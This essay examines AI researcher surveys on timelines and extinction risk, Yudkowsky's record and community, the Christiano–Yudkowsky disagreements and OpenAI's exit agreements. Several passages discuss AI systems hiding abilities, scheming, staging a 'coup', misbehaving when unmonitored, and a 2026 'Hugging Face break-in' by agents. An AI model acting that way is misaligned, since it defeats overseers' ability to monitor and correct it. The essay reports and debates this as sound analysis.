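AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and, since 2023, in one journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published only in September 2026. The group sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing people it had invited by mistake.

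Two questions get most of the attention. One is about when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. The other is about the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A third question, about when machines could perform every occupation, is less famous but also matters.

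| Fieldwork | Respondents | Even odds that machines can do every task | Even odds that machines can do every occupation | Median probability of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

In the latest round, 51% of researchers put the probability of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. LeCun's figure was below 0.01%, which is well outside the mainstream of his field, and it is wrong to claim that serious AI researchers all dismiss the danger. The same researchers disagree about what to do. When asked what pace of global development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

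People often shorten the result to "a 10% chance of extinction", which leaves out half of the question. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that respondents may have assigned only a small part of that probability to literal extinction. Some wrote comments about other outcomes.

### One event, two dates

Researchers in the latest round expected machines to beat people at every task 56 years before they could do every job. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at all of them should also be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years in all three earlier rounds and say they don't know why. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected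 to be among the last automated. Thinking about real jobs brings to mind obstacles that the word "task" does not, and Hinton's forecast about radiologists gave such obstacles too little weight.

The format of the answer also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the years in which the probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the probability after fixed periods, usually ten, twenty and fifty years. In 2023 the first group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second group gave it the same chance within 34 years. The published date combines both groups' answers.

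Grace and colleagues combine the forecasts by fitting a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves. The headline year is the one in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement calls. The average curve may also not match any researcher's view. If one researcher is certain that the machines will arrive in 2035 and another is certain that they will arrive in 2100, the average stays at 50% for the 65 years in between.

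Answers about extinction are steadier. AI Impacts used three wordings, one limited to the next hundred years and one limited to humans failing to control AI, and in 2023 every median was 5% or 10%. But Grace also reports an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who first showed people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had them answer in the form "1 in X". These people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that this has been seen only once, and that somebody who means 0.0001% would naturally enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. Her second point rules out the idea that respondents were clumsily rounding up a tiny number, but many of them may still have had no particular number in mind until somebody asked.

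Survey results also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and companies and governments could lose that much to AI without anybody dying. This makes the result hard to compare with the AI Impacts results, even though it sounds much worse.

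### The people who didn't reply

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts wrote to in 2023 took part, and about 10% did in 2024. A low response rate matters little if the people who reply think like the people who don't, but researchers who are alarmed about AI may be more likely to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 round framed its questions and linked the survey to Effective Altruism.

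Grace defends the survey well against the charge of bias. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people $50 to take part, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so hardly anyone quit over the questions about extinction. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply but gave higher probabilities of extinction, so a more balanced sample might have produced higher estimates. Her best evidence comes from researchers who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Activists can't have produced this group's median, which was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

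The survey is strong evidence of what AI researchers believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. The evidence against bias in the survey is that people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer as everybody else. But a researcher who makes up a figure on the spot, perhaps because he has seen 5% in the news, would probably have given the same figure whether or not the danger was real. In terms of likelihood ratios, a thousand such answers add very little evidence about the danger.

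*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how a highly self-selected sample answers. Before an event at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a slightly reworded version of the question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. The new wording and two years of AI progress may explain some of the gap between the two results, but most of it probably comes from who chooses to attend an event about AI and extinction.

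The AI Impacts sample has a different gap. It probably under-represents staff at the companies that build the most capable models, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. Their testimony would add the most, and a reader can't assume that a professor of computer vision shares their views.

Survey results also depend on who counts as an expert. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56% of its AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares this with its own sample of practitioners, 33% of whom had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. The figures could both be right, since the two teams asked different people.

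### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, wanted to know what AI researchers worry about when nobody suggests an answer. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 replies. Their reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. The analysed replies came from 4.3% of the people invited.

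O'Donovan and colleagues' key question to AI researchers was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology, whose dangers lie mostly in how people use it, and that a few powerful voices have distorted the public debate. They also object to asking researchers for probabilities, because this treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how varied their views are.

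The 3.4% figure is less damning than it seems, because respondents could name only one worry, which gave every worry a small share. 95% of AI researchers did not name bias, for example, but that doesn't show they think bias is unimportant. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control", meaning whether AI follows human values and stays under human control, as a separate category with 4.0%. Adding the smaller categories for advanced AI, safety and disempowerment brings the total to 12% at most, which would put it level with malicious use.

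Still, the two surveys don't fit together well. It would be odd for someone who really believed in a 10% chance of extinction or something like it to worry more about fake news. The same tension appears within AI Impacts' own results. In December 2024, 83% of respondents said AI spreading false information was cause for substantial or extreme concern, and only 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. This may be partly because the questions about concern covered the next thirty years, while the main extinction question had no deadline. Many researchers may also not be firmly committed to their 10% estimate.

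### Do unworried researchers know less?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, explains the disagreement by suggesting that many sceptics have never encountered the arguments. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 answers. Respondents rated how well they knew various terms and how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety terms.

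The abstract misstates his most quoted figure, saying that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as its own survival. In the results, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. A table gives 63% who had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so at least 37% knew something about it. Most of these experts were still unfamiliar with a basic argument for taking the risk seriously, but fewer than the abstract suggests.

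The sample is also smaller than it looks. The percentages given for respondents' careers are consistent with 86 people rather than 111, and the average scores for safety researchers are all exact sevenths, which suggests that there were seven of them. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated is −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion, although Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern strong.

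If ignorance explains the lack of concern, teaching sceptics the arguments should change their minds. But the causation could easily run the other way, because people already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety than people who think it is nonsense. Similarly, people who know a lot about homeopathy tend to believe in it, but their belief isn't evidence that it works.

A third possibility is that the correlation comes mostly from the few safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, that would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else. Recalculating the correlation without them would be an easy first check.

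AI Impacts' much larger sample gives the ignorance theory only slight support. In 2023, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities of extinction than those who had not. Thinking about a subject is different from reading the literature on it, but we would expect a bigger gap if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism.

An experiment could separate these explanations, and Field ran a small one. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. He found no significant change in opinion. Few people change their view of the future after reading for five minutes, and with only 87 participants left by then, or about 22 per text, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

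A better version would recruit several hundred machine-learning researchers who hadn't read the literature and pay them to take a several-week course. They would be randomly assigned to study the case for concern, the best sceptical replies, or something unrelated. The organisers would test what participants had learned, rather than ask how familiar they felt, and measure their concern before the course, after it and a year later. If the first group became more worried and the second less so, that would show that researchers can be persuaded, not that they had been ignorant. The ignorance theory would have much stronger support if people who had studied both sides ended up more worried.

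### Looking for the certainty trough

MacKenzie's certainty trough predicts that the people who make a technology are less sure about it than those one step removed. O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support this for the researchers closest to AI. Their evidence is thin. They found that researchers have many different worries, but members of a group can disagree widely while each is quite certain, like the two imaginary forecasters with their dates of 2035 and 2100. They also compared researchers mainly with the British public, who are much more than one step removed.

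The researchers were very sure on some questions. Fewer than 1% said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Researchers at companies were more likely than those at universities to say the public worries too much. This could be evidence against MacKenzie's trough if company researchers are closest to the technology, or for it if they are his committed users, who trust what their employer sells.

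Grace and colleagues have better evidence on what individuals think. In 2023, 68% of their respondents expected high-level machine intelligence to do more good than harm, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of the pessimists gave at least the same chance to an extremely good one. AI researchers therefore seem unsure, as the certainty trough predicts. Testing the rest of the theory would mean asking the same questions of engineers who train the largest models, managers who buy AI products, investors and the public, and getting a range as well as a best guess from each person. The trough predicts that the managers and investors would give the narrowest ranges.

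### How quickly the answers go out of date

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, researchers brought their predicted date for high-level machine intelligence forward by thirteen years, after it had moved by only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT was released between those two surveys. A survey from December 2024 therefore can't show what researchers think in late 2026, after another period of rapid change.

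A more recent but small poll by the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. The apparent shift from 2024, when 34% favoured a slower pace, is uncertain because the questions differ and, with 103 people, each percentage could be off by about ten points even if the sample were random. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed. The poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks.

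The Forecasting Research Institute tries to keep its results current by questioning the same panel of experts repeatedly. It also questions members of the public and "superforecasters", people who have forecast very accurately in the past. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives forecasts from all three groups.

The institute asks panellists some questions about how the panel will answer, and the results are easy to misreport. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute asked what share of panellists would describe progress by 2030 as "rapid", then presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. A panellist with no doubt about how fast AI will progress could still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to choose "rapid".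 The institute has since corrected its report.

Questions about measured results let readers check the panel's forecasts against events. One in the June report concerns the longest software task that the best AI model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters, who are chosen for their forecasting rather than their knowledge of AI, expected eight hours by 2028, and the public by 2037. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the figure would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, so the experts' answers imply a sharp slowdown that had not yet begun. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the organisation that measures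 these tasks added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so people who had answered in April had used older data.

AI Impacts asked about 18 of the same tasks in 2016 and 2023, and for 15 of them respondents gave a later expected date in 2023. A researcher can be wrong about dates and still be right about catastrophe, because predicting what AI will be able to do is different from predicting whether people will keep it under control.

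## Eliezer Yudkowsky: authority conferred by a community

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are the two people most responsible for the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, and some of Yudkowsky's admirers think almost nobody else can reason clearly about it. Yet Yudkowsky, who was born in Chicago in 1979, left middle school because of chronic health problems and never attended high school or university. He has never worked at a leading AI company, and he would probably not be invited to take the AI Impacts survey, which goes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences.

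### How a blogger shaped a field

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit that became the Berkeley-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It set out to build superintelligence, but he later concluded that the hard part was alignment, or making such a system follow human values. From 2006 he wrote essays on probability, philosophy and bias for a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 he founded LessWrong, a forum for people who wanted to reason better. He also wrote a very long Harry Potter story with a scientifically minded Harry. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent researchers say these writings helped them decide to join the field.

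People with more conventional standing then spread his ideas. Bostrom, at Oxford, drew on them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss them in a standard AI textbook. A student who meets the same argument on a forum, in Bostrom's book and in the textbook may count three sources when there is only one, taken up by scholars who thought it deserved attention. Their judgement still has some value, because they could have ignored the argument.

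Influential readers didn't always approve of him. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is a transcript of a meeting between Yudkowsky's team and three visitors, including Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky began by saying that the visitors often told each other that something MIRI was doing was "a bad strategy", and that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why.

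Yudkowsky reached a much larger audience in March 2023, when he wrote in Time magazine that governments should stop large AI training runs worldwide and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

### What votes, invitations and grants measure

LessWrong members earn "karma" when others vote for their posts and comments, and members with more karma have stronger votes. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a newcomer and two from a member with 1,000 karma. Members can also cast a strong vote, which is worth about ten points from the two or three members with the most karma. The Effective Altruism Forum, which runs on similar software, has the same kind of system. In *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one commenter was dismayed to learn that insiders there could have up to 16 times an outsider's voting power.

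The usual defence of weighting votes is that on most websites, newcomers drawn to a popular page outvote everyone else. Weighting does prevent that, and it makes a score a better guide to what established members think. Those members often know the subject, but they became established by pleasing earlier established members. If the early members shared a mistaken assumption, the system would keep giving the strongest votes to people who share it.

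In 2022 LessWrong added a second vote to comments, for agreement. The first vote is supposed to mean "I want to see more of this" and the second "I think this is true", though neither records whether the voter checked anything. Only the first affects karma and the order in which comments appear, so members can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. That is better than most forums manage. But when the second vote was introduced, one user predicted that the two scores would usually go together, and others wanted agreement to keep affecting the rankings.

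How people receive criticism of Yudkowsky also depends on the audience. In August 2023 somebody posted an attack titled "Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong" on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, within a minute of each other. A list of links beneath a later copy of another article shows it with 47 points on the Effective Altruism Forum and minus 32 on LessWrong. The scores don't show whether LessWrong's readers were loyal to him or knew the subject better and spotted bad arguments.

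Invitations and money also depend on trust. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people who have won "significant trust" from its members, and Transformer reports that working on alignment for a living is not enough to get in. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing people for a new team, said it was "just so much easier" to take somebody he already knew. Karma, invitations, citations and grants are therefore reasonable evidence that well-informed colleagues find a person's work useful. But the same few hundred people may be voting, inviting, citing and advising the funders, in which case an outsider can't treat the four as independent evidence.

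Esteem for someone can also keep people from disagreeing publicly. In June 2022, after Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect disaster, one researcher wrote down his disagreements but kept them to himself until Paul Christiano published similar ones. Yudkowsky, annoyed, asked "Why privately?!" and wondered whether other people were waiting for Christiano to go first. If they were, the earlier lack of public objections was very weak evidence that people agreed with Yudkowsky.

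### Garfinkel's list of bad predictions

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to lose to AI and could at best "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, noticed that it upset many people although it contained hardly any new argument, and concluded that they were reacting to who had written it. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, asked whether Yudkowsky's past forecasts justified so much trust. He gave six examples:

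| When | What Yudkowsky thought or did | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and by default destroy humanity | Wrong |
| 2001 | His own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| 2008 | A small team with little computing power would make a sudden breakthrough | Unsettled, but progress so far has taken enormous computing power |
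| Early 2010s | The chance of doom was around 50% | Impossible to score; Garfinkel thinks the arguments had large gaps |
| 2016 | "Coherence arguments" were a strong reason to worry | Disputed |
| Up to 2022 | He had not publicly reckoned with this record | Not a forecast |

The first two are the clearest misses. Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast, so it may be unfair to judge him by it. Garfinkel replies that the forecast was serious, because Yudkowsky helped found an institute on the strength of it. It also closely resembles what he believes today about a different technology. The 2001 forecast suggests that he overrated his own technical ideas. His institute was designing a programming language called Flare, and claimed in the documentation that it would solve problems no other language realistically could.

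The 2008 example comes from a debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers having a deep insight, going into a basement and writing an AI clever enough to rewrite itself. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and the past decade has mostly supported Hanson on that. But Hanson also praised CYC, a project to give computers common sense by typing in facts, and that project now looks like a dead end.

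Coherence arguments start from a theorem that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain rules of consistency acts as though they were maximising some quantity. Yudkowsky used this to argue that a very capable AI would pursue a goal single-mindedly. Critics answered that almost any behaviour can count as maximising something, so the theorem is little help in predicting what an AI will do. Garfinkel later admitted that there was a more charitable reading of Yudkowsky's argument, and that he might drop the example.

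Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked", and he had used the ones that came to mind. A forecaster who was right 94 times out of 100 would still have six failures to list. Nobody can calculate a success rate from such a list without also knowing the successes and the total. The list is better evidence of a tendency, since the two clearest failures were both dramatic, confident and early.

Garfinkel concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than that of any other clever person who had studied it for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate was a low-to-middling single-digit percentage this century, which he pointed out is still extremely high. After reading the replies, he conceded that he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's failures against his long experience and early insight, and that even this fairly mild conclusion was "importantly under-supported".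 He still believed that Yudkowsky's record showed a bias towards drama and overconfidence.

### Good ideas and bad probabilities

The AI researcher Richard Ngo was Garfinkel's main critic in the comments. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but called him one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. He argued that people with cleaner records had mostly never made a big claim, and that a mixed record was "the price of entry" to a new subject. He thought the best evidence in Yudkowsky's favour was that the effective altruism movement had moved strongly in his direction over ten years.

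The strength of that last point depends on why people changed their minds. Agreement from people who examined his arguments is evidence in his favour, but people who were moved by admiration are like the followers of Goldman's guru. Garfinkel had just described a large reaction to an essay with almost no arguments.

Ngo's argument about originality is stronger. Yudkowsky developed many of the early arguments for AI risk while most academics still dismissed the subject, and a reader looking for ideas worth studying should probably start with the people who had them first. Garfinkel answers that having an idea first doesn't make someone good at judging how likely it is to be true. The first person to take the covid lab-leak theory seriously, for example, isn't necessarily the best judge of it today. A pioneer may be attached to his theory, or may have been early only because he was too confident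 to wait for evidence.

Ngo also doubted that the exact probabilities matter much. He imagined an organisation that is useful only if Yudkowsky's main claims are right. Yudkowsky thinks that is 90% likely and everyone else thinks it is 10% likely. Suppose we halve his figure to correct for overconfidence, and then give him 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

That is about twice the 10% we would get by ignoring him, and a factor of two is small compared with the other uncertainties in deciding on a grant.

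Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, thought the stakes were far larger. He guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at about 99.99%. On that estimate, work on other threats to human survival, such as an engineered plague, has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of mattering, because otherwise AI kills everyone anyway. At a 50% chance of doom, the same work has a 1 in 2 chance of mattering, which makes it 5,000 times as valuable.

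Shah and Ngo get such different answers mainly because Shah uses Yudkowsky's number alone, while Ngo mixes it with other people's. If we give Yudkowsky's 99.99% a weight of 30% and an estimate of 50% the remaining weight, the work on plagues matters in about 35% of worlds. If Yudkowsky had said 95%, it would matter in about 37%. A reader who mixes opinions therefore needn't care much how extreme his number is, but should care a lot about its weight, which Garfinkel's list bears on. The real danger is to frightened newcomers who adopt 99.99% without mixing in other estimates.

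### Christiano's 19 agreements and 27 disagreements

Christiano's work at OpenAI gives him the technical record that Yudkowsky lacks. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) responded to Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism with 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement.

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky on points that would startle most outsiders. He thought that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, possibly in an abrupt "coup", and that there would probably be no consensus about the danger until it was already serious. He also agreed that companies could build profitable AI without solving alignment, so the market would not force them to solve it in time. Christiano plainly wasn't deferring to Yudkowsky, so his agreement is much better evidence than an admirer's would be.

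Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most about whether people can learn from smaller failures. Yudkowsky argues that humanity must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, because nobody would survive a failure to try again. Christiano accepts that but thinks researchers can learn much beforehand from weaker systems. He expects such systems to exist because companies constantly train AI to do impressive things, and that training would weed out a system that hid its abilities while waiting for its chance. He argues that long before an AI could overpower everyone with nanotechnology, other AIs would have either sped up research, including alignment research, or killed people in "more boring ways".

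Yudkowsky often compares training an AI with natural selection, which favored reproduction but produced humans who use contraception. Christiano prefers to compare it with animal breeding, since developers can choose what to select for. He thinks humans bred for friendliness over many generations would probably be friendly, though the method might fail with minds far more capable than ours. Both comparisons are loose, but Christiano's at least includes someone who is trying to get a good result.

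Overall, Christiano thought that Yudkowsky raises good considerations and then makes claims "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". He also complained that many of Yudkowsky's predictions would come true only later, so nothing that happens now can count against them. He argued that if twenty years of thinking had given Yudkowsky better intuitions than other people, Yudkowsky ought to be able to forecast something sooner, and he offered to make competing predictions on any question Yudkowsky chose. On Yudkowsky's track record, Christiano noted one old failure, a bet that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson.

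The two had already recorded one pair of competing forecasts earlier in 2022, when Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability, which is a likelihood ratio of at least 2 in favour of his way of forecasting. It would take several more results like that to outweigh the failures on Garfinkel's list, and this one concerned the speed of AI progress rather than the danger.

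Christiano's careful list also attracted less attention than the Yudkowsky list it answered. In *Christiano on agreement/disagreement with Yudkowsky*, a reader on Christiano's side admitted that Christiano lacked Yudkowsky's "rhetorical oomph". Confident writing is shared more widely, so someone who learns about AI risk from the most popular writing will get a gloomier picture than someone who asks researchers individually.

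### Is AI safety a closed community?

Outsiders have criticised the whole community that gave Yudkowsky his standing. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own way of producing knowledge. They studied its forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses her career based on what she reads there and takes a job building language models. She reads safety research on the same forums in her spare time, and can do all of this without having to meet anyone who thinks the whole idea is mistaken.

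The field's money comes from few sources. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave the field large sums through its Future Fund in 2022, before going bankrupt that year. The largest source now is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving, which according to Transformer has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Researchers, funders and company staff also live with, date and employ one another. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so Transformer's criticism deserves slightly more weight because it goes against its own interest.

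Transformer also reports that another group of researchers has warned about studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its users. They compare these studies with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' behavior. Much of the work on scheming comes from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect AGI soon. A biased reading could survive in such a group because the people likely to review the work share the bias.

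The community's best reply is that it argues in public. Anyone can read Garfinkel's examples, Christiano's 27 disagreements and the 2013 transcript in which visitors told MIRI that its strategy looked bad. Transformer grants that the forums host detailed, good-natured and fast debates that academic journals seldom offer. The participants also disagree a lot. Garfinkel's estimate of a few per cent is further from Yudkowsky's near-certainty than from the 5% median that AI Impacts found among researchers who had hardly thought about the question.

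This answers the charge of secrecy well but the charge of shared assumptions less well, because somebody who finds the idea of AGI confused has little reason to spend years on a forum about it. Garfinkel himself suspected that people who had studied AI risk for a long time might, as a group, overestimate it for this reason. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, once listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

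Mainstream computer science is hardly a neutral judge, however. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the scholars Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who think that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what the field can publish. Researchers in AI ethics, who often oppose the AI safety camp, also mostly co-author papers with one another. Agreement with a closed group is better evidence when it comes from people who had no social or financial reason to agree. By that standard, Hinton and Bengio are better evidence than anybody Yudkowsky recruited, although they too have read the community's arguments.

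### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky took his case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. The book became a New York Times bestseller. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies train AI systems rather than design them, and so end up with systems whose goals nobody chose. They say a superintelligence with such goals would have no reason to keep humans alive and would easily defeat them. They want governments to stop anyone from building one.

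The physicist Max Tegmark, the actor Stephen Fry, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, endorsed the book. As with an open letter, readers don't learn who declined. Bernanke's Nobel Prize is in economics. He praised the book's account of the risks that advanced AI "could pose", which is a much weaker claim than the one in the title.

Some of the most useful criticism of the argument came from people close to the community. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, objected that the argument needs a sudden leap in AI's abilities and that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend one. Garfinkel had found the same gap in the older arguments. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, thought Yudkowsky and Soares slid from claiming that AI's goals will be imperfect to claiming that they will be catastrophic.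 Adam Becker, a science writer further from the community, complained in The Atlantic that the two had no scientific case.

Other critics targeted the authors. Stephen Marche, in The New York Times, likened the book to a Scientology manual, a comment on its tone and the company its authors keep. Yudkowsky's lack of a degree is also an easy target, though Garfinkel, who was not a fan, thought some people made too much of it. It is a reason not to take his word for things, but it has no bearing on whether Collier's objection has an answer, and it doesn't apply to Soares, who has worked as an engineer at Google and Microsoft.

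In 2026, the Hugging Face break-in and Christiano's new alarm made the book's argument harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky's subject had become respectable, but he was not one of the three speakers who briefed Congress at the Capitol.

The break-in is strong evidence against the view that AI agents would never do such a thing. It is much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's, since both expected AI systems to misbehave. If it had a probability of 90% on Yudkowsky's view and 70% on Christiano's, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3. The results of developers' attempts to fix the problem will be more informative. If later models behave better even in situations nobody tested, Christiano was right that people can learn from small failures how to avoid large ones. It would support Yudkowsky's view if later models passed the new tests but still misbehaved wherever they detected no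 monitoring.

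## OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn: what former employees are free to say

Yudkowsky has never worked at a company that trains the largest models, so he can't report what happens inside one. Former employees can, and their testimony is often the only first-hand evidence the public gets. But readers need to know whether those employees were free to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements restricted what many former employees could say about the company and barred them from disclosing the restriction.

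### What the exit papers contained

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper 2024), published in Vox, revealed the terms of the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees. Its non-disclosure part covered confidential information, as such agreements do at most technology companies. Its non-disparagement part forbade employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed breached it.

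OpenAI enforced these terms by threatening employees' vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. According to Piper's report, quoted in Willison (2024), anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all of this equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars. Companies often pay people extra to leave quietly, but OpenAI was threatening to take back pay for work they had already done. In two cases that Piper described in a follow-up story, former employees had seven days to decide whether to sign.

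The ban on mentioning the agreement did the most harm to outsiders' judgement. We can ignore a person's silence if we know they can't criticise a company, but outsiders couldn't tell who was bound. William Saunders resigned in February 2024 from the team responsible for controlling superintelligent AI. When asked why, he answered "no comment", which might have meant a contract, a private reason or nothing at all. Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher who left in April, was able to say publicly that he had no such obligation. Because only people who were free could say so, asking former employees whether they were allowed to criticise OpenAI was more useful than trying to interpret a polite farewell.

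OpenAI backed down quickly. The day after Piper's story, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his apology, which called it "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai" and said he hadn't known about the clause. Piper's follow-up then showed his signature on documents that gave the company broad powers over employees' equity. He may not have read them closely. His assurance that OpenAI never used the clause is less reassuring than it sounds, because the threat alone could keep former employees quiet.

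Later that month OpenAI began telling former employees that they were released from the ban on criticism. As first reported, the release applied only to one-directional agreements, not to those in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. By August a spokesperson was saying that OpenAI had voided the provisions "for all current and former employees", according to Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). Whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements could illegally penalise people for talking to federal officials. Staff for Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, had asked for the agreements, but OpenAI had not yet provided them.

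### What Kokotajlo risked

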